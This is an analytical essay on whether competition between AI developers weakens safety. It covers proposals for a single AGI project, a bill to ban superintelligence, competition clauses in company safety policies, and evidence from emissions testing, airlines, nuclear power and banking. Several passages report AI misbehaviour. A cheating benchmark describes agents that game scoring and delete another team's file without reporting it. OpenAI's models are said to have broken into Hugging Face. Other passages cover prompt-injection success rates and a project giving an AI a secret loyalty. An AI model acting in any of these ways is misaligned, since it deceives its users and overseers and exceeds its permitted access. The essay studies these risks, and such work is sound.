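In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned", safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* later repeated the promise and mentioned a cap on shareholders' returns, also meant to weaken the incentive to take catastrophic risks.

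The charter adds that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach AGI that benefits everyone. In the race model, this is very low enmity, which makes a race safer. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival qualified.

OpenAI no longer makes the promise. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles* and wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods of working with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Developers would then pause jointly but stay separate. Euronews (2026) connected the change with a post on Altman's personal blog, in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

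This is an argument against any single project, including one led by OpenAI. Yet according to reports reposted on SoylentNews, Altman said earlier in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think nationalisation was likely.

### One project for the world

Governments could also create the single project themselves. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would inspect and audit any effort above a certain threshold. The growth limit resembles what people now call pacing, and OpenAI still supports a version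 of it. Its *AI policy window* asks governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, worked out the first option in more detail. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work as follows:

- **A ban on everyone else.** Member countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside the consortium. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, would have to block larger ones.
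- **Control of chips.** Members would monitor the supply of advanced chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.
- **Slow progress inside.** Researchers would first try to build provably safe models that were no more capable than existing ones. If they succeeded, they would move on gradually, and if not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.
- **Shared benefits.** All members would receive the results, such as medical discoveries, even if few of their own scientists worked there.

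The threshold is a tenth of the one in Anthropic's June framework. A company above it would face a prohibition, whereas Anthropic's plan would require tests and reports. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the threshold further as training became more efficient.

Hausenloy and colleagues reject checks on finished models because a model might become dangerous during training, so somebody has to watch the training constantly and be able to abort it. This is a good reason to supervise training, but embedded evaluators could do that at five companies as well as at one. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

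A better reason for having one project is that no rival would be hurrying it. Having one project could also mean fewer attempts to build AGI, and so fewer chances to lose control of it. If each developer that builds AGI has an independent 10% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one developer and 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵). The difference is smaller if the five use similar methods, which would tend to fail together. But a single project that built five generations of AGI might also take the risk five times.

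The plan does not include a way to persuade the United States and China to join. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility, though they imagine that a few national moratoriums might grow into a treaty.

### National projects

Most calls for an American project have aimed for speed instead. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues for speed, citing China's announced infrastructure investments of about $250 billion. It also warns that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways, and recommends controls like the nuclear chain of command so that no person or group could use it unchecked.

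A project whose purpose is to beat China would move the race from companies to states and might also bring in new competitors. After American export controls cut allies off from Anthropic's best model, Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* (June 2026) that a country might reasonably conclude that it needed its own frontier model. The argument depends on two assumptions, that frontier AI gives a decisive advantage and that allies cannot rely on the United States for access. Leicht has questioned both but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

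Some people on the left want public ownership for other reasons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize AI companies without rescuing their owners. The first plan would leave Google, Meta and xAI in private hands, so it would create a public competitor rather than a single project. That could still encourage private firms to be more careful, as a cautious public project does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

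Governments can also gain control gradually, without reducing the number of developers. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, government contracts and national-security vetoes as early forms of nationalisation, and notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. A government that owned part of a developer would have a financial interest in approving its models. The R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, opposes both central management and public ownership, and observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for them.

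### Less racing at home and more power in one place

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the consequences of merging all Western AGI projects. It concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but that nobody should be confident either way.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. It would also end some useful rivalry, since competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

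The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If American developers are seven months ahead and pooling their chips gains them another four, the project has an 11-month lead and can use more of that time for safety work. But if China responds by merging its own developers and gains five months, the lead falls to six. Forethought expects China to respond in a similar way and to try harder to steal the American model. Bureaucracy might also slow the project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it difficult to pause at the critical moment, even with a longer lead.

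Power would become more concentrated in several ways:

- The project would have more resources than any one of the separate companies, and no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct.
- It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- It would work more closely with the government, and each would be less able to act as a check on the other.

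In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. It could do this by giving the AI a secret loyalty, so that the AI served the group while appearing to work for everyone. Outsiders would be more likely to discover this if several companies had comparable technical knowledge.

Good design could reduce these dangers. For instance, the project might be limited to pretraining and safety testing, and be required to share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. But the duty to share would rest only on policy, because a monopoly wouldn't need to sell good products to survive, as competing companies do. Forethought has not found a convincing way to stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

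This conclusion depends on debatable judgements. Forethought thinks regulation could control most of the harmful racing between Western companies, and puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentration of power to reduce it. The optimism about regulation also looks less justified at the end of 2026, since Congress has still not passed a law to slow the race. But the administration's sudden restrictions on AI models that year are a reason to worry about a project controlled by one president.

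Another way to limit racing, Forethought suggests, is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains much more capable AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors also want to keep several developers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they recommended in July 2026 a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would advance slowly and be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

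### How a safety merger differs from an ordinary one

Companies that want to merge usually argue that they will gain from scale, avoid duplicate spending and end wasteful rivalry. These arguments all apply to AI developers, but they do not necessarily support a merger on safety grounds.

A merged developer could train a larger model with its combined chips. That would be a commercial advantage, but it would bring powerful AI sooner, so a merger meant to improve safety would have to ensure that the extra resources went to precautions.

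Merging AI companies would avoid duplicate training costs. If two companies each spend $20 billion training similar models and share $50 billion in revenue, they make a combined profit of $10 billion. A merged company that trained one model and kept all the customers would make $30 billion. Forethought points out that these savings need not lead to a monopoly, because a second company can still cover its costs if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training one model. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the extra expense. Some duplication is useful for safety too, since a second team might notice a fault the first missed.

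Rivalry that companies call wasteful often benefits their customers through lower prices and better products. The safety argument is that the same rivalry can harm people who are not customers. A merger could therefore be bad for buyers and still good for the public. However, while a merger's savings show up in a company's accounts, nobody can observe a catastrophe that the merger prevented, so a company could easily claim the safety benefit without delivering it.

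Companies that merged genuinely for safety could give up many of the usual rewards. Forethought mentions restricting the project's right to make money, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Companies that refused such limits would look more like firms seeking a monopoly.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Even a single project with ideal owners might not know how to control what it built. If nobody can safely train a model above a certain threshold, exempting one project from a ban is as dangerous as exempting a private company. Hausenloy and colleagues would answer that their consortium would stop if it could not prove its models safe, but supporters of a ban do not want to rely on the builder to stop.

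Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill therefore includes central approval, but only for AI that falls short of superintelligence.

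Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have covered models already on sale. By the time they introduced the bill, the AI had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to their statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any AI capable of disempowering humanity. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt some other capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans.

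Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, the same penalty as for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. These penalties are much harsher than the fines and blocked releases in most approval plans, and might deter a company that would treat a fine as a cost of winning the race.

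The sponsors argue partly from the companies' own promises. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some training, but for weeks rather than until new rules exist. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path.

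Other critics doubt that approval can work at all. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams (2026) reported. A permanent ban raises a similar problem, because somebody must decide whether a planned model would exceed human abilities in most domains, and a developer might not know until it had trained the model. The temporary pause depends less on such judgements because it would stop all advanced development.

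The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Trump opposes a slowdown, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, according to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that support for strong action could grow quickly after another shocking incident, and that people would then rally around "ban superintelligence" because it is easy to explain.

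### Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

The first reason is strongest against a halt by the United States alone. The Sanders and Casar bill would make international agreements and export controls national policy, but the American pause would begin whether or not China agreed to one. Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones, so China might not gain on the United States by the full length of the pause, but it could still catch up during a long one.

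The benefits matter personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A permanent ban would give up any cure that only superintelligence could find, while a temporary pause would postpone cures. How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the delay would make it less likely.

The third reason is the most disputed. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but that leaves the decision to a company in the race. His argument for pacing also gives some support to a pause. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says current models offer an almost endless supply of useful evidence, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly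 reduce the risk. Researchers could do much of that work without training a more capable model. Amodei could reply that a slowdown has a better chance of adoption, and that researchers also need to see how problems change in stronger models.

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that a ban would be hard to enforce because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are attempting it. They said stopping it would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. The same objection applies to a single worldwide project, which would also require detecting secret training elsewhere. It applies less to approval of a few known companies, whose large data centres are difficult to hide.

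### Four arrangements compared

The arrangements differ most in how easily a country could reverse them. Lawmakers can repeal an approval rule and still have several developers. After a merger, they would have to divide the combined project's staff, chips and models, then wait for new competitors to become viable. The US government sued to break up the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect only in 1984. An AI project might gain far more power than AT&T ever had, and gain it much faster.

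The table compares four ways to organise frontier development within one country or alliance. The ban does not have its own row because no developer could lawfully lead above the prohibited level, and below that level the Sanders and Casar bill would allow approved developers to compete.

| Arrangement | What racing remains | Who can check the leader | Who can cheat | How it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
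| Open competition | Full racing at home and abroad | Rivals and customers; courts after harm has occurred | Any developer can neglect safety, though it breaks no common agreement | Lawmakers can add rules at any time |
| Cartel | Little between members while the agreement holds; outsiders and foreign developers still race | Other members, outside rivals and competition authorities | Any member, by secretly moving faster | A member can leave, or competition authorities can break it up |
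| Approved rivals | Racing to win each approval and within the permitted pace; foreign developers still race | The authority, its evaluators and rivals | Developers that hide internal use or manipulate tests; evaluators that favour a company | Lawmakers can repeal the rule, and the separate companies remain |
| Single project | Rivalry between internal teams; racing with foreign projects unless they join | The government and any independent overseers, without a domestic rival of equal skill | The project's leaders; outsiders that train models secretly | Lawmakers must split the project and rebuild competition, perhaps against its resistance |

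## Does competition make developers less careful?

The race models assume that a developer takes more risk when it has close rivals. This is hard to check for AI because nobody can observe the same company with and without competitors. Developers' written policies, testing times and test results provide some clues. Studies of other industries provide better measurements because competition in those industries increased in some places or periods and not in others.

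### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its policy for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

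OpenAI may lower these safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- Lowering the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this.

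The clause is based on what OpenAI calls marginal risk. Suppose terrorists have a 0.1% chance each year of getting an AI model's help with a biological weapon when every developer has strong filters. A rival then releases a model without filters, and the chance rises to 5%. If OpenAI also relaxed its filters, the chance might rise only to 5.1%, because the terrorists could already use the rival's model.

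This makes sense for one company, but less so if every company has the same rule. If the careless developer's safeguards rate 20 out of 100, all the others could drop from 90 to 21 and still be more protective. The least careful company would then set the standard for the industry. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

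In February 2026, Anthropic dropped commitments to slow down or stop that had applied whatever its rivals did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix sets out how the company's commitments vary with competitors' behaviour. The first two commitments in it apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

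| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
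| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other three. It describes the situation that most worries people who think competition is dangerous. Anthropic adds it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

Anthropic has said that competition influenced the change. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

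Competition was only one reason for the new policy. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that it doubted any company could reach the highest level of security alone. A developer without rivals would have had both problems. Anthropic added that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

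These documents show that competition affects what the two companies are willing to promise, but not that either has released a less safe model because of it. The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows of the table, because only the competitors differ. Anthropic commits to more caution when it has a clear lead than when a careless rival is close behind, as the theory predicts.

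### Testing time and release dates

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after these reports.

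The report is more direct evidence than a written policy because it describes what OpenAI did. But its sources were anonymous, and it covered only one company. Automated tests can also do in hours what once took people weeks, so less time doesn't necessarily mean less testing. The detail about GPT-4 is harder to explain away, because a test lasting a few days would miss a hazard that testers find only in the second month, unless the tests had improved a great deal.

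Releases became very frequent in autumn 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five new models within nine days: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), Gemini 4 Hydrogen (12 November) and Gemini 4 Neon (18 November), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (both 17 November). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

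Closely spaced release dates are weak evidence of haste. A company that tested every model for three months could still release one every two weeks by testing six at a time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October for an earlier model in the series, has a section on independent external testing, so Google had not stopped checking its models altogether. Developers can also reuse some safety work across related models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures.

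Some reasons for frequent releases are also unrelated to competition. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning required less training than before. Amodei attributes much of the faster progress in 2026 to AI's help with AI research. A monopolist could have used both, though it might have released the results more slowly.

Rapid development, whatever its cause, can make testing less useful. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. If models improve faster than researchers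 can complete a careful study, a developer must either wait or rely on quicker tests. Competition discourages waiting, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes waited.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is the main argument that competition can make developers more careful. Besides the effect on hiring, he expects customers and publicity to push companies towards safe practices, published safety methods to spread, and detailed risk reports to help the public oversee the industry. He does not mean that a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does. He accepts that commercial competition causes a "very real" race to the bottom, but thinks the race to the top can counteract it.

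OpenAI's framework contains the best evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that two kinds of report it adopted in 2025 parallel those in Anthropic's policy. In another, it credits Meta's policy with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

Anthropic also claims that its first policy, published in September 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI published its first version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order is consistent with the claim, but governments were also pressing for such policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 several companies promised to publish them. Anthropic probably influenced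 these policies, particularly their form, but it is hard to say how many would exist otherwise.

Exceptions to safety commitments might spread the way good practices do. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, but once one careful company has such an exception, others can more easily justify their own.

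More recently, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, soon after Anthropic made its own commitment in September. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea", the Los Angeles Times reported. This is some evidence for the race to the top, because a company that cared only about speed would have had little reason to match a rival's offer to admit inspectors. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave it a strong reason to accept inspection anyway. The commitment was also only a promise, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, pointed out that until companies settle and publish the terms, such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

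The practices in these examples may have spread because outsiders can see them and they are a small burden compared with losing a lead. Anthropic also takes cost into account in its policy, promising to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if the cost is similar or lower.

Other companies have had mixed responses to a more expensive practice, Anthropic's use of filters against biological weapons. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that the filters also block many legitimate questions from biologists, and that competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. Anthropic has kept its filters, and some other companies have introduced similar ones. But the competitors' advertising is an example of the market rewarding a company for being less strict.

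Amodei also concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, but he argues that the greater influence it gains over other developers is worth it. Any developer could use the same argument to justify racing, and nobody has measured whether a leader's good example reduces risk by more than its progress increases it.

### Cheating rates under similar pressure

If competition largely determined how careful developers are, companies under similar pressure should produce similarly safe models. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, published results on 1 December that allow a rough check of this. Its test measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without doing the task properly.

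*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using and does not report it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

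| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences in cheating rates are too large for competition alone to explain. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, so a company can reduce cheating while still competing. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without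 doing the task. Developers who make the effort can correct this with better training tasks.

However, the results do not show that competition is harmless. If it raised every developer's rate by five percentage points, the differences between them would stay the same, and this test could not detect the effect. Competitive pressure may also differ between developers. In some versions of the race model, the weaker teams take the most risk, which fits the finding that the two developers that dominated the frontier had the lowest rates. But the same pattern would appear if the richest companies could afford better safety teams.

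The rankings also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 ranked first with an 11% chance of cheating and Muse Spark 1.3 second with 39%. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have scored 39% or more, although OpenAI did best on Gray Swan's test, which used later models. Grok had a very high rate on both tests. Google's models did best on a different hazard, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

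Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to companies it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. These ties are a reason for some caution about OpenAI's top position, but Google DeepMind and xAI are also clients, so a wish to please customers would not explain their poor results.

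Public rankings might strengthen the race to the top, as Kolter hopes. A business that uses an AI agent does not want it to delete files and hide that it did so, so a low cheating rate is a selling point. It is less clear that customers would pay for protection against harm to other people.

### Emissions tests in New York

The same difference between customers and other people arises in car inspections. Many American states require regular emissions tests but leave the testing to private garages. The car's owner wants to pass, but if a dirty car passes, everyone nearby breathes the pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. It compared pass rates at garages with many nearby competitors and garages with few, allowing for differences between the cars.

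Garages with more local competitors passed cars at much higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages used leniency to win business. This was not a randomised experiment, so unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods might explain part of the result. But the loss of customers is direct evidence that competition gave garages a reason to be lenient. In a study of California's inspection market, the economist Thomas Hubbard (2002) similarly found that owners were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

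To illustrate the pressure with invented numbers, suppose a garage earns $20 from each yearly emissions test. If it has no competitor nearby, failing a car makes the owner 10 percentage points less likely to return, for an expected loss of $2. If it has several, the owner is 50 points less likely to return, and the expected loss is $10. If passing a dirty car carries an expected penalty of $5, the garage without competitors does better by failing the car, while the garage with competitors does better by passing it. An expected penalty of $15 would give both a financial reason to fail it.

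New York also capped the price of a test, so garages had fewer lawful ways to compete. AI developers can compete on price and quality, so the pressure to be lenient may be weaker for them. That pressure still exists where safety measures inconvenience customers, as Anthropic's filters do.

The study is even more relevant to AI evaluators, because the garages were private inspectors enforcing a public rule. Under the Frontier Act, several licensed verifiers could compete for the developers' business. If developers chose their own, verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as the garages did. Credit ratings are a second example. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals issued more favourable ratings that were worse at predicting default. Anthropic has suggested assigning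 evaluators at random, which would remove this incentive because a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

### Airlines after deregulation

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of American airlines' fares and routes, and many new airlines entered the market. Accident rates continued their long decline, although critics had feared that lower fares would leave less money for maintenance.

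Aircraft, navigation and training were improving anyway, so accidents might have fallen faster without deregulation. Because the decline alone does not prove that competition was harmless, researchers looked for differences between airlines and for changes in how they worked.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. If competition reduces an airline's profits, it could make that airline less safe even while the industry as a whole becomes safer. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, found a substantially higher risk of death per flight on jet airlines founded after deregulation than on established ones. But fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change such a comparison, and Kanafani and Keeler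 (1989) found no significant safety difference between new and old airlines.

Evidence about maintenance is more reassuring. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, used the histories of individual engines and found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation, but the engines did not fail more often. Some of the earlier maintenance had apparently done little for safety. A company under pressure may therefore cut work that was of little use, and this could also explain reports of shorter AI testing. But an airline can count engine failures, whereas an AI developer may not find out for a long time that it cut a useful test.

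Airlines probably remained safe because passengers are both the customers and the likely victims, the crew is on board, a crash is impossible to hide, and the Federal Aviation Administration kept its authority over safety. Pressure from customers alone might not have been enough. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that a serious crash reduced an airline's market value by only about 1% on average and had little effect on demand for its flights. The airline's loss was much less than the harm the crash caused.

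### Nuclear plants after electricity deregulation

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to earn more.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. Suppose safety incidents fell from ten to six a year at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The drop at the others presumably reflects progress across the industry, so the method attributes only two of the four fewer incidents at the sold reactors to the sales. Hausman applied it to several measures, including unplanned events that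 can lead to an accident, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also produced more electricity.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, estimate that operating performance improved by 10%, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service. This suggests why the owners did not neglect safety. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, a company that sells at market prices loses revenue, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to its customers. Careful operation became more profitable because it prevented shutdowns.

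Davis and Wolfram's study is good evidence that a profit motive need not make a hazardous industry less safe. It is weaker evidence about how the number of companies affects safety, because ownership became more concentrated at the same time. By the time of the study, the three largest companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity. The new owners could also learn from running many reactors, as a merged AI developer might.

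The reactors' owners were also not in a race. An owner that took an extra month over repairs lost a month's sales but did not fall permanently behind its competitors. Hausman could measure only the minor events that might precede a serious accident, because there were no meltdowns.

### What a bank has to lose

The dispute over competition and risk has run longest in banking. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American bank failures became more common in the 1980s. Deposit insurance had always let banks gamble partly at the insurer's expense. Keeley argued that limits on competition had kept banks careful by making a banking licence profitable enough to protect, and that banks had less reason to be careful as competition reduced the licence's value.

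For example, suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn it 10, or risky ones that earn 30 half the time and ruin the bank the other half. Depositors are insured, so if the bank fails, its owners get nothing but owe nothing. The risky loans therefore earn the owners 15 on average. If the bank survives, it can also expect future profits worth V. Safe loans are worth 10 + V to the owners and risky loans 15 + V/2, so the bank prefers safe loans if V is greater than 10. A bank protected from competition, with a V of 40, chooses the safe loans (50 against 35). If competition reduces V to 4, it chooses the risky ones (17 against 14).

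Keeley tested this on large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s. He measured market power by the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value. Banks with higher ratios held more capital to absorb losses and paid lower interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, which suggests investors considered them safer. The ratio is an imperfect measure, though, because good management might make a bank both valuable and safe.

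Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reached the opposite conclusion by also considering borrowers. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans. Suppose a business has a safe project that returns 10%. It can repay a loan at 6%, but at 12% it would need a riskier project. Competition between lenders would lower interest rates and could make their loans safer. Their paper was theoretical, but Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) later tested the idea on about 2,500 American banks and on banks in 134 other countries. They found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail.

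Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, combined the two effects. Lower interest rates make borrowers safer but leave the bank less income from good loans to cover the bad ones. In their model, adding competitors to a very concentrated market first reduces the risk of failure and then increases it. Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) found little relationship on average between bank competition and stability across 598 estimates from 31 studies. Opposite effects may cancel out in that average, but it does not support a general rule that competition makes banks less stable.

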